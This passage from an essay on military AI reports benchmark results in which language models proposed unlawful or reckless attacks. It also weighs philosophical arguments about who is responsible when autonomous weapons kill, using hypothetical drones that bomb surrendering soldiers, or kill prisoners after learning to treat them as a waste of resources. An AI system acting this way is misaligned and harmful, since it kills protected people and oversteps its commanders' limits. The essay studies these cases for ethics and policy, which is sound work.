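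More able models are therefore likely to do better on average, but even the best of the nine broke the law in 8 percent of the cases where it could have. If a brigade used it to plan 50 attacks, each with one legal constraint, and the rate stayed the same, about four of the plans would be unlawful.

Models perform worse under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.95 when the sides were nearly equal to 0.76 when one heavily outnumbered the other, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.88 to 0.60. Li and colleagues report that models in the lopsided fights proposed premature retreats or reckless attacks. Scores also fell when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or added contradictory reports, as happens in real battles. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which an irrelevant emotional story shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear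 cases. Drinkall's simulations add the effect of time, but they used weaker models than *WARBENCH* did. *WARBENCH* asked for single decisions, so neither study shows whether a model that respects 92 percent of constraints on its first decision would still do so on its fortieth. Developers have since released stronger models, which might perform better.

### From the simulation to the weapon

The models in these tests did the work of a planning staff, which is also how armed forces have been introducing language models. Drinkall lists several American projects, including Thunderforge, which drafts operational plans and tests them in simulated wars, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning. Such a model proposes an attack and an officer decides whether to carry it out. The model is not an autonomous weapon system, but it would become part of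 one if its proposals went straight to the drones without an officer's approval. The proposals would be no better or worse, but a strike on a refugee camp that the officer would have rejected would go ahead.

A simulation also gives the model its facts in words. In Drinkall's list, a hospital is labelled "hospital", and a *WARBENCH* scenario describes the civilians. A real weapon has to identify them from camera images, and it can make mistakes there before any moral judgement begins, as the governor could. Success in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a weapon would behave well. Failure is more informative, because a model that bombs a labelled hospital is unlikely to be more careful when it has only an image of a blurred grey roof. Even so, Drinkall warns against applying his results directly to models retrained for military use, since retraining could make them better or worse.

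Hardware may be a bigger obstacle than either of these. The models with the best legal scores run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once an enemy has jammed its link. It then has to rely on a model small enough to run on board. In early 2026 that meant models like the last three in the table, which took about half a minute to reach a decision on a powerful gaming laptop. Compressing them to 4 bits cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds on average, but they still met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios. Small models are improving, and a later one may do much better. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested, though, the ones that performed worst were those a drone would have had to use after losing its link, when it most needed to make its own decisions.

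## Whether commanders and designers stay responsible as weapons act on their own

Suppose a drone running one of these small models loses its link and bombs a hospital. The officer who launched it did not pick the hospital, and the engineers who trained it did not mean it to attack hospitals. Both can say that the machine chose the target. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this kind of problem its name, although most of its examples were civilian.

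### Machines that keep learning

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. This manual may be unwritten. Everyone knows what candles do, so someone who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

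Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost.

He then imagines that the vehicle learns. Each time it crosses some ground, it stores a picture of it and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. If it falls into a hole now, the technician can say that none of his commands sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was reasonable, since similar ground usually looks similar, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after reaching Mars.

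Matthias argues that programmers gradually lose control over their machines. They can read and correct every line of a conventional program, but they can only test how a neural network behaves. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, it may change after the tests, and it has to make some mistakes to improve. For example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might make an executive miss an important meeting by leaving him waiting for half an hour. Matthias concludes that nobody controls such machines well enough to be responsible for everything they do, and that society cannot realistically give them up.

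That last point is weaker for weapons than for lifts, since many states have given up anti-personnel mines. An army can also stop a weapon from learning once testing is over, so that it uses the same version it tested.

Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance does not help decide who is responsible for a particular failure. But a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible even though he could not predict whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. So his argument shows at most that nobody controls the particular mistake, and somebody may still be responsible for deciding to use a machine that makes mistakes.

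### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in 2007. In his case of the aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, he allows the AI various motives, including revenge for destroyed robots. His argument about who should answer for the bombing goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can fairly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
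2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled, so it is unfair to hold them responsible.
3. Its commander does not control those choices either, so it is unfair to hold her responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody could really punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

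*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separates arguments like Sparrow's from worries about proliferation or abuse by states, which depend on circumstances. Better treaties might deal with proliferation, but if Sparrow is right, the problem of holding someone responsible gets worse as AI improves.

Sparrow says that killing enemies when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin". He adds a practical reason for requiring someone to be responsible, since courts could not otherwise prosecute war crimes. The rules of war would also weaken, because a rule against attacking civilians has to apply to somebody. He accepts that some accidents have no culprit, but he objects to weapons that make this normal. He thinks anti-personnel mines already do, since nobody decides who will step on one.

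Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on that risk when it chose to use the weapon. More importantly, an autonomous weapon can learn from experience and make choices its programmers did not encourage. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

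Armies usually hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as she would be for an artillery shell that landed off target. Sparrow accepts this approach for existing weapons but thinks it is odd for weapons that are supposed to be "smart". Autonomy must be more than unpredictability, which alone would make a weapon less likely to hit what its user intended, because armies hope that more autonomous weapons will be more accurate. An autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it chooses its targets, and the commander's orders influence that choice but do not determine it.

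Sparrow compares this situation to the use of child soldiers. A child with a rifle can make many decisions that no officer controls, but does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. The problem does not depend on reliability, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular man than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow describes a region between tools, whose users are responsible for what the tools do, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. Anything in this region acts too independently for others to be responsible, but cannot be responsible itself. He expects machines to enter the region and doubts that they will ever become full moral agents.

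By his own account, the weapons of 2007 had not entered it, and no later weapon is known to have done so.

### Whether every death needs a culprit

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the first premise by comparing weapons with bridges. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, he is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood would have done more good elsewhere. They call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

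For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. Suppose it is acceptable for a malaria drug to make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. A regulator would need figures for thousands of patients to judge whether the drug meets that standard. The company that sells the drug is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is reliable enough.

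Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If that were the best anyone could do, some of the deaths would be nobody's fault, although they would still transgress the victims' rights. Public authorities would have to set the standard, engineers to meet it, and commanders to use the robots within the limits it assumes. How much these people have to answer for depends on how well they do those jobs, and does not fall merely because the weapon acts with less supervision.

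Hellström suggests something similar when he compares military robots with road traffic. Societies know that traffic will kill people, but they accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, and they rarely hold anyone responsible for deaths that a lower speed limit or a safer road might have prevented. He says a society could likewise decide to share responsibility for its robots. Responsibility would then shift from individuals to society as the robots became less predictable.

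Robot patrols differ from traffic because most people who face the risks of traffic also use the roads, while enemy civilians have no say in whether robots patrol their streets. Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection with a world borrowed from *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars and Rats, Badgers and Moles have to walk. In that world, somebody, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian.

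They reply that the right comparison is with a war fought by human soldiers, not with peace. Villagers below a new dam face a risk that the dam will burst, but they are better off if natural floods used to be more likely to drown them. The distribution of risk matters as well as the total. In one of their examples, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. These three policies would all save lives:

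| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal protection | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy is objectionable because it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. The third is unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think that a robot army could be like the third, with its own soldiers out of danger and enemy civilians safer than before. They therefore require that the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. If human soldiers would kill 30 civilians in a campaign, robots that would kill 20 meet the first condition, but they fail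 the second if engineers could build robots that would kill 10.

This is a good answer to the demand for a culprit, but it depends on the total risk, not only the risk in each attack. An army that no longer loses soldiers may attack more often. If human soldiers made 100 attacks and killed an average of 0.3 civilians in each, 30 would die. If robots made 400 attacks and killed an average of 0.1 in each, 40 would die, even though each attack was safer on average. Who sets the standard is also a problem. A regulator that approves a weapon answers to people who will not be attacked with it, unlike a drug regulator, which answers to the people who will take the drug.

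### What designers can control

Designers have more control than Sparrow's comparison with parents suggests. A company can test a drone in 10,000 simulated situations before selling it and recall it if it performs badly, which parents cannot do with a child. The company may be unable to predict which truck the drone will attack, but it decides what to test, what error rate to accept and whether to sell the drone. If the drone keeps learning, the company may be able to monitor what it learns. Designers who choose to build a machine that can change in unknown ways can be held responsible for that choice, even if they cannot be held responsible for each result.

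In practice, it can also be hard to find the responsible designer. Hellström notes that hundreds of people may have written the millions of lines of code in a robot. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". She also listed other obstacles to accountability, including the habit of blaming the computer and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. These obstacles can leave a court unable to identify who is to blame, but they are not a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense. A programmer who ignored a failed test, for example, was still responsible, and better records might have identified them.

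### What a commander controls

Commanders already answer for subordinates who make their own decisions. Under a 2014 US Army regulation, they are responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". Taken as a moral principle, this conflicts with Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is fully responsible, but the captain who heard him threaten to do it and left him on guard may be fully responsible too. Hellström points out that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so an officer keeps hers when she gives someone else an order.

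But the captain is to blame because he could have moved the soldier to another post. An officer may have no control over a drone after launch, though she does decide whether and where to launch it and how long it operates.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that this is enough. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

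- if she gave it, the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not happen in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound controls whether the drone bombs it. If she orders the drone to patrol a region and attack any lawful targets, she does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in slightly different conditions it might have bombed another truck or nothing. But she does control whether anyone there is at risk of being bombed. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but it would be absurd for him to use that as an excuse.

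However, the killer wants someone to die, whereas the commander does not want the drone to bomb prisoners. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise, even if she made the right decision. She is to blame only if she was reckless or negligent.

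Himmelreich thinks a commander is answerable in the same way, but he does not think she is responsible for the particular bombing. He notes that others would say she is, either because they use a weaker idea of control or because they think people can be responsible for the uncontrolled results of a choice they did control, as in the case of a drunk driver.

Himmelreich's argument seems right about the launch, but it establishes less than it may appear to. The commander controls the outcome that the drone is in the air and "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed". The quoted part covers everything the drone might do, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling the launch. How much she has to answer for must then depend on how large the risk was and what she knew about it. Himmelreich says it is foreseeable that a drone will sometimes attack the wrong people, by misidentifying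 them or forming a bad intention, because no human or machine is perfect. But it is foreseeable that almost anything might go wrong. A man who lends his car to a careful friend knows that drivers sometimes kill people, and we do not usually make him answer for it if his friend kills someone. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk.

In his view, greater autonomy leaves the commander about as responsible as before, since she still controls the launch, but it changes what she is responsible for. The relatives of the dead soldiers could learn why she sent the drone but might never learn why it bombed those men.

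### Sparrow's answer, and accepting blame in advance

Sparrow calls holding the commander responsible the only possible solution, but he thinks it only moves the injustice, because it meets the duty to the dead by risking unfair punishment for an officer who had no control over what happened. This is a strong objection to trying the officer as if she had ordered a massacre, but a weaker one to making her explain the launch or removing her from command if she ignored a warning. Sparrow tends to treat responsibility as fitness for punishment, and much of his disagreement with Himmelreich comes from this.

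As Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind?*, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard try to remove the unfairness by permitting the use of an autonomous weapon only if a person has already accepted responsibility for the actions that nobody could foresee. They call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes that nothing terrible will happen but agrees that, if it does, it will reflect on her own moral character. Commanders, designers and developers can all take the gambit. Under this proposal, people must accept more responsibility as weapons become more autonomous, because they can foresee less of what the weapons will do.

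Accepting a risk makes it fairer to hold someone responsible for the consequences, as long as she could have refused. A lieutenant whose career depends on saying yes cannot freely refuse, so her acceptance does little to justify holding her responsible. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which has an operator type her name before a mission, could record her acceptance without showing that she gave it freely.

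Consenting to take responsibility also does not make someone guilty. A mother might sincerely offer to go to prison for her son's crime, but a court that let her would be punishing an innocent woman. Similarly, an officer can accept a duty to explain, pay compensation or resign if a drone does something unforeseeable, but accepting that duty does not make her guilty of murdering the prisoners. The proposal therefore gives the relatives someone to turn to, but not someone who is guilty of the killings.

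### The child soldier comparison turned round

Simpson and Müller think that child soldiers are a bad example for Sparrow to use, because the adults who send them to war are plainly responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children made some of their own decisions, but nobody thinks this reduces Kony's responsibility for the people they killed.

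Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a responsibility gap in other cases. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. An army that sent out nearly autonomous robots would differ from those parents because it would have armed the robots and sent them to fight. It is negligent to give a dangerous job, even a legitimate one, to someone who lacks the competence for it, and Simpson and Müller say that the negligent are responsible for what follows. They would therefore hold the army responsible, along with the politicians who approved the robots' use.

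The reply works well against an army that knowingly deploys an incompetent robot. It is less convincing when the robot has passed every test anyone could think of and then does something terrible. That robot is less like a child with a rifle than like a new driver who passes his test and then deliberately runs someone over, and the examiner was not negligent in passing him.

### People inside mixed teams

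Sparrow notes that a version of his problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may depend on a display that labels other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

Devitt (2022) examines teams like this and argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. Bad information excuses them unless it was their own fault that they lacked better information. She worries about "cooked apples", her term for good soldiers whom a military puts in a position where they cannot act well, then blames when things go wrong.

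Devitt's main example is a civilian one, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, went back to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert at 0.2 seconds. The operator was on her phone and did not grab the wheel until 0.02 seconds before the impact. The year before, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had also made the safety system less sensitive because the alerts distracted drivers. By Devitt's account, the operator alone bore the legal blame.

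The operator could have watched the road, so she bore some of the blame. But researchers have known since studies of British radar operators in the 1940s that people who only monitor a machine stop paying attention. Uber had also removed the colleague who might have helped her. A soldier who has watched a weapon make 50 correct attacks is in much the same position when it begins the next one.

Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries blame civilian deaths on a few bad individuals even when rules of engagement, procedures and training made the deaths likely. Devitt therefore holds military organisations morally responsible alongside their members, while acknowledging that some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt. Sparrow did not consider the organisation as a candidate for responsibility. As machines take over more of the work,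 some of the operator's share of responsibility should, in fairness, shift to the organisation that designed her job.

Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, also appeals to collective moral responsibility. He would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but thinks some with a human on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. The Uber crash suggests that those conditions should include giving the human enough time to notice a mistake and enough to do to stay alert.

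### A proposed proof that some responsibility must go missing

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to show mathematically that some teams of people and AI systems must have a responsibility gap. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members of a team:

- Only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- No member's share is larger than the probability with which that member could have foreseen the outcome.
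- At least one member gets more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The result applies to teams in which people and machines influence each other in a loop. For example, a targeting program might make a recommendation to an officer and then adjust to her response. The result also assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human policy and an independent part, that a team member can foresee an outcome if and only if that member affects it, and that the loop settles into a single stable state.

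Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They call the lowest result in the loop Λ. They then argue that for some outcomes, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. In a loop with *n* members, the shares can therefore add up to no more than *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than the required total of 1 whenever

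Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose a loop contains an officer and two programs, and each program scores 0.9 on both measures. Λ is then 0.81, so no member can take a share larger than 0.19. The three shares add up to at most 0.57, which leaves at least 43 percent of the responsibility with nobody. In a loop of three, the shares can no longer cover all the responsibility once Λ passes about 0.67. Beyond that point, the total the members can take falls steadily as autonomy rises, and more supervision or record-keeping helps only if it makes the machines less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 computer-generated teams, which tests whether their program matches their formulas, not whether the formulas describe real teams.

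The requirement about foresight is hard to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a sleeping person, who dies. Under the requirement, he could take at most one sixth of the responsibility, because he could foresee the death with a probability of only one sixth. Nobody else did anything, so nobody would be responsible for the other five sixths, even though the case involves no machine autonomy and no loop. The requirement wrongly ties a person's responsibility for risking a harm to how likely the harm was. The example also contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that the requirements can always be met when there is no loop.

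The proof also has a gap. If nine missions in ten end in a strike, an officer who knows nothing about the program's reasoning can still predict a strike with 90 percent confidence. An appendix includes this background probability when it derives a related limit, but the limit in the main proof leaves it out. The contradiction depends on that limit, so the proof as written does not establish the theorem.

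Even a repaired version would leave out the people Sparrow asks about. It concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so the general who put the system into service and the company that trained it get no share of responsibility by definition. It also would not cover a drone that flies off alone, because it is not in a loop with anyone. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest a sensible alternative for teams: holding the group jointly responsible, as courts sometimes do when several defendants cause one indivisible harm.

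### Three versions of the surrender case

Who is responsible for bombing the surrendering soldiers depends a great deal on what people knew beforehand.

In one version of the case, tests have shown that the drone often fails to recognise surrender at dusk. The commander has read the test report, and she launches the drone at dusk against troops she expects to surrender.

In a version with a foreseeable kind of error, the drone has no known fault, but it misreads a gesture about once in 500 attacks, and it does so in this one.

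In the version closest to Sparrow's original, the error is unforeseeable. The drone recognises the surrender, but it has kept learning since its last test and now treats prisoners as a waste of resources. The tests gave no sign of this.

Few of the writers discuss all three versions, so some of the entries below extend their principles to cases they did not consider.

| View | Known fault | Foreseeable kind of error | Unforeseeable error | Human responsibility as autonomy rises |
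|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The commander, or the maker if it hid the fault | Probably nobody, since an error rate gives no control over a particular error | Nobody | Falls |
| Sparrow | The commander | The commander, as with a stray shell | Nobody, without unfairness | Falls |
| Himmelreich | The commander, who is also to blame | The commander answers for the risk but may not be to blame | The commander probably still answers for the risk | Stays level |
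| Simpson and Müller | The commander, and perhaps the makers and regulators | Nobody is to blame if the drone is reliable enough | Those who armed and sent it, if it was nearly autonomous | Stays level |
| Hellström's traffic comparison | The commander, like a driver who knows her brakes are bad | Society as a whole | Society as a whole | Falls for individuals, grows for society |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | The commander | Whoever accepted responsibility beforehand | Whoever accepted responsibility beforehand | Grows |
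| Devitt | The commander, if she was free to refuse | Mainly the military organisation | Perhaps the organisation, but no individual | Falls for operators, grows for the organisation |

On every view, someone is responsible for a known fault, however autonomous the drone is. The views differ on foreseeable errors, mainly over whether anyone is to blame or only has to explain what happened. Sparrow's argument works only if the errors are unforeseeable and typical of the weapon, since he allows for accidents.

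A weapon's unexpected acts are unlikely to stay unforeseeable for long. Once a drone has bombed prisoners to avoid having to guard them, everyone knows that this model can do so. If the army sends it out again without finding out why, the next bombing results from a known fault, and the commander and her superiors are responsible on every view in the table. A drone that kept learning might do something new and terrible each time, but after several such incidents the army could hardly claim that it did not expect another.

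## Whether the machine itself can be held responsible

If a drone taught itself to bomb prisoners and no test gave any warning, the people who built and launched it would have their best excuse, and only the drone would be left to hold responsible. We would readily consider holding a human soldier responsible in its place. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley imagines a battalion whose better training makes it safer for civilians than any before it. If one of its soldiers committed a war crime, the battalion's good record would not settle whether she deserved punishment. Cogley is arguing against Simpson and Müller, who assess robots as products with an acceptable failure rate. He thinks a sufficiently autonomous robot could deserve punishment too.

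### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow holds that a morally responsible agent must be a fit object of reward or punishment. He asks what punishing a machine would involve. A robot that earned wages could pay a fine. Its owners could lock it up, restrict it through its programming, shock the electrodes it uses to sense damage or, for a war crime, destroy it.

Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers and its suffering moves us as a person's would. A dead soldier's sister would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears were short of oil, or that it could no longer play chess online. If the robot's treatment really was punishment, Sparrow adds, then on learning that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we should feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it compensation. A machine could make far better battlefield decisions than any human and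 still fail this test, and Sparrow believes that no machine will ever pass it.

A machine that could be held responsible would be a full moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. In Sparrow's words, "Our machines would have become our soldiers". This creates a paradox, because armies want robots partly so that their soldiers do not have to die.

This removes one reason for building such machines but leaves others, such as their speed. Also, if an army could copy the robot's memories before each mission, an enemy missile might destroy only its body. The paradox does not rule out that the machine could be responsible.

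The requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer is more doubtful. A murderer who is content in his cell is still to blame for the murder. Sparrow can accept this, because he requires only that we can conceive of punishing the culprit, and we can easily conceive of making this man suffer. But we blame the murderer for what he knowingly did, and his capacity to suffer seems to matter only when we decide what to do with him.

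### Robots that respond to blame

Hellström suggests that it may make sense to "punish" a robot that changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame. Such a robot might even meet Aristotle's description of a responsible agent as one worthy of praise or blame. Hellström notes that engineers already use simple forms of this learning, inspired by the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which describes how animals and people learn from the results of their actions. Some philosophers regard moral responsibility as a social tool for encouraging good actions and discouraging bad ones, and on that view it is reasonable to blame a robot that improves when people blame it.

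Learning from blame may be necessary for being a fit target of it, but it can't be enough. A dog learns to stay off the sofa when its owner shouts, and a spam filter improves each time someone marks a message as junk, yet nobody thinks the filter deserves a reprimand.

Cogley requires more of a robot than Hellström does. His robot would have "machine guilt", meaning that it could represent that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and revise its view of similar actions as a result. It would also tell its critics that it was doing so. It would feel no pain, because its makers could leave out anything like the nerves that detect dangerous heat, pressure or chemicals. Its moral abilities would cover only the work it was trained for, just as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could not play chess.

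Cogley argues that such a robot would deserve blame because blaming it could serve the usual purpose of telling a wrongdoer that an action was wrong, in the hope that the wrongdoer will acknowledge it. In his version of Sparrow's surrender case, the robot deliberately bombs the surrendering soldiers because it knows that other enemy troops recently pretended to surrender and then attacked. Its critics could point out that every soldier in the column had laid down his arms and was waving a white flag. The robot could accept that this obliged it to hold fire, and change how it judges the next surrender.

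Cogley admits that disabling or destroying a robot might not strictly be punishment, since the robot could not be seriously harmed. He calls it "punishment*", with an asterisk, when it expresses condemnation. If people punish one another to deter, educate, restore trust or condemn, he sees the same reasons for punishing* robots. If all that is missing is the satisfaction of seeing the culprit in pain, he thinks we should question our desire for it. Since the robot would have little or no moral status, sending it to war in a person's place would still spare someone, and Sparrow's paradox would not arise.

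### What a punishment would change

A very simple learning system shows what is at stake. Suppose a drone stores a value for each thing it can do when it meets soldiers with raised hands: 6 for attacking and 1 for holding fire. It chooses the higher value, so it attacks. Reviewers then give the attack a score of −10, and the software moves the stored value halfway towards that score:

new value = 6 + 0.5 × (−10 − 6) = −2

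Holding fire, at 1, now has the higher value, so next time the drone will hold fire.

The "punishment" changed one number from 6 to −2. An engineer could have typed in the new number and produced exactly the same drone. The minus sign is not evidence of anything like pain either, because the drone would have made the same choices if the designers had added 20 to every value and every score. It would have started with 26 for attacking and 21 for holding fire. The reviewers' score would have been +10 instead of −10, and the value of attacking would have fallen to 18, which is still below the value of holding fire.

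A real system might store what it learned across millions of numbers, so nobody could type in a correction. Scoring its behaviour might be the only practical way to change it. But the system might learn the wrong lesson from a score. If its software could not tell raised hands from raised rifles, a bad score for attacking someone with raised hands would also discourage lawful attacks.

One way to tell punishment from repair is to ask which other machines should receive it. If the army owns 500 drones with the same software, it would be reckless to correct only the one that dropped the bomb, even though the other 499 have done nothing wrong. St Amant and colleagues imagine a robot that is found after a crime and says it is only an exact copy of the culprit. Correcting it anyway makes sense if it is just a machine, but if it is a moral agent, we are blaming it for what it would have done in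 other circumstances. They compare this to a neighbourhood where almost everyone rolls through a stop sign and one driver hits a child. The other drivers were just as negligent, but it seems unreasonable to blame them all for the child's injury.

In another of their examples, the robot says that it is no longer the culprit because its software has since been updated. An engineer can deal with this by checking whether the fault is still there. If it isn't, there is nothing to repair. But a court would not free a murderer merely because he had taken a pill that made him harmless.

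By these tests, the drone with the two stored values should be repaired. Cogley's robot is a harder case because it would represent the bombing as a wrong, which the number −2 does not. But Cogley concedes that its makers could have it revise its views as soon as someone explained the mistake, without punishment*. If the robot understood the explanation, criticism might be appropriate, but disabling it as well would add little. Cogley says that punishing* robots would show the enemy that we take their deaths seriously, but scrapping a drone shows them little if the army can replace it the next morning.

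### Accountable without being responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes two responses to the difficulties that computers create, which are to reconsider what a moral agent is and to rethink responsibility itself. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the first approach in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change its own rules based on experience. They count such an agent as a moral agent if it can do good or harm, even if it has no mind.

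Floridi and Sanders say that such an agent can be morally accountable, meaning that it is the source of a good or an evil, without being morally responsible. We can likewise judge the actions of small children and some animals as good or bad while holding their parents or owners responsible. This accountability is much weaker than that of an officer, who has to explain her actions and face the consequences.

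The distinction is useful in practice because investigators could identify a particular drone as the source of an unlawful attack and take it out of service without first settling whether it has a mind. A town can likewise remove a dangerous dog without deciding whether the dog is wicked, but the owner is still held responsible when the dog bites someone. Sparrow doubts that anyone can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon in this way, and calling the weapon accountable does not identify a person who can be.

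Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, rejects even the label of moral agent. She sets out five conditions that an event must meet to count as an action open to moral judgement:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause this behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
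5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions, with their internal states as the cause. For example, a drone's internal states make it release a bomb that harms people. But she denies that computers can meet the first condition. In her example, John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John forms an intending to act and shoots her. Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom.

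She considers the reply that neural networks can also be unpredictable. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom, which she admits is mysterious. Our ignorance is a reason for doubt, but it cannot support her stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents by themselves.

Philosophers also dispute whether responsibility requires this kind of freedom. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) uses a thought experiment adapted from Harry Frankfurt. Black means to shoot Jones. Unknown to Black, scientists have put a chip in his brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. He does not change his mind, so the chip does nothing and he kills Jones. Black could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. If so, the fact that a machine's behaviour is completely determined would not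 by itself rule out responsibility.

The other half of Johnson's account, that a designer, an artefact and a user act together, does not depend on freedom. When a child steps on a landmine years after a war, nobody intended to kill her, but people designed the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods. Its designer and user may no longer know how it works, but to Johnson this only means that they took a risk. Like Himmelreich's commander, they have to answer for taking it. So even readers who think a future machine might form intentions can accept her warning against describing its behaviour as if no people were involved.

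### Companies, ships and drones

The law already punishes companies, though they are not human beings. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) asks whether, if companies can be responsible, machines could be too. Floridi and Sanders complain that ethicists have accepted companies as agents only because companies can be reduced to identifiable groups of people.

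But those people make a big difference to blame. If a court fines a company for poisoning a river, its directors can understand the judgment, feel ashamed and change how the factory works, and its owners lose money. Hellström acknowledges that a company's responsibility may really be the collective responsibility of its employees and owners. A drone is not made up of people, so the comparison shows that the law can treat something without a mind of its own as a person, but not that a drone deserves blame.

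In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think the law should use this freedom. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants to solve practical problems, and they propose granting these separately. An AI could be subject to sanctions, for example, without having a vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

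Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A court can arrest a ship and hear a case against the ship itself. If the owners don't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to compensate the victims. Courts do this because the ship is in the harbour while its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is guilty. Leibo and colleagues want something similar for an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize the AI's money or withdraw the registration it needs to do business.

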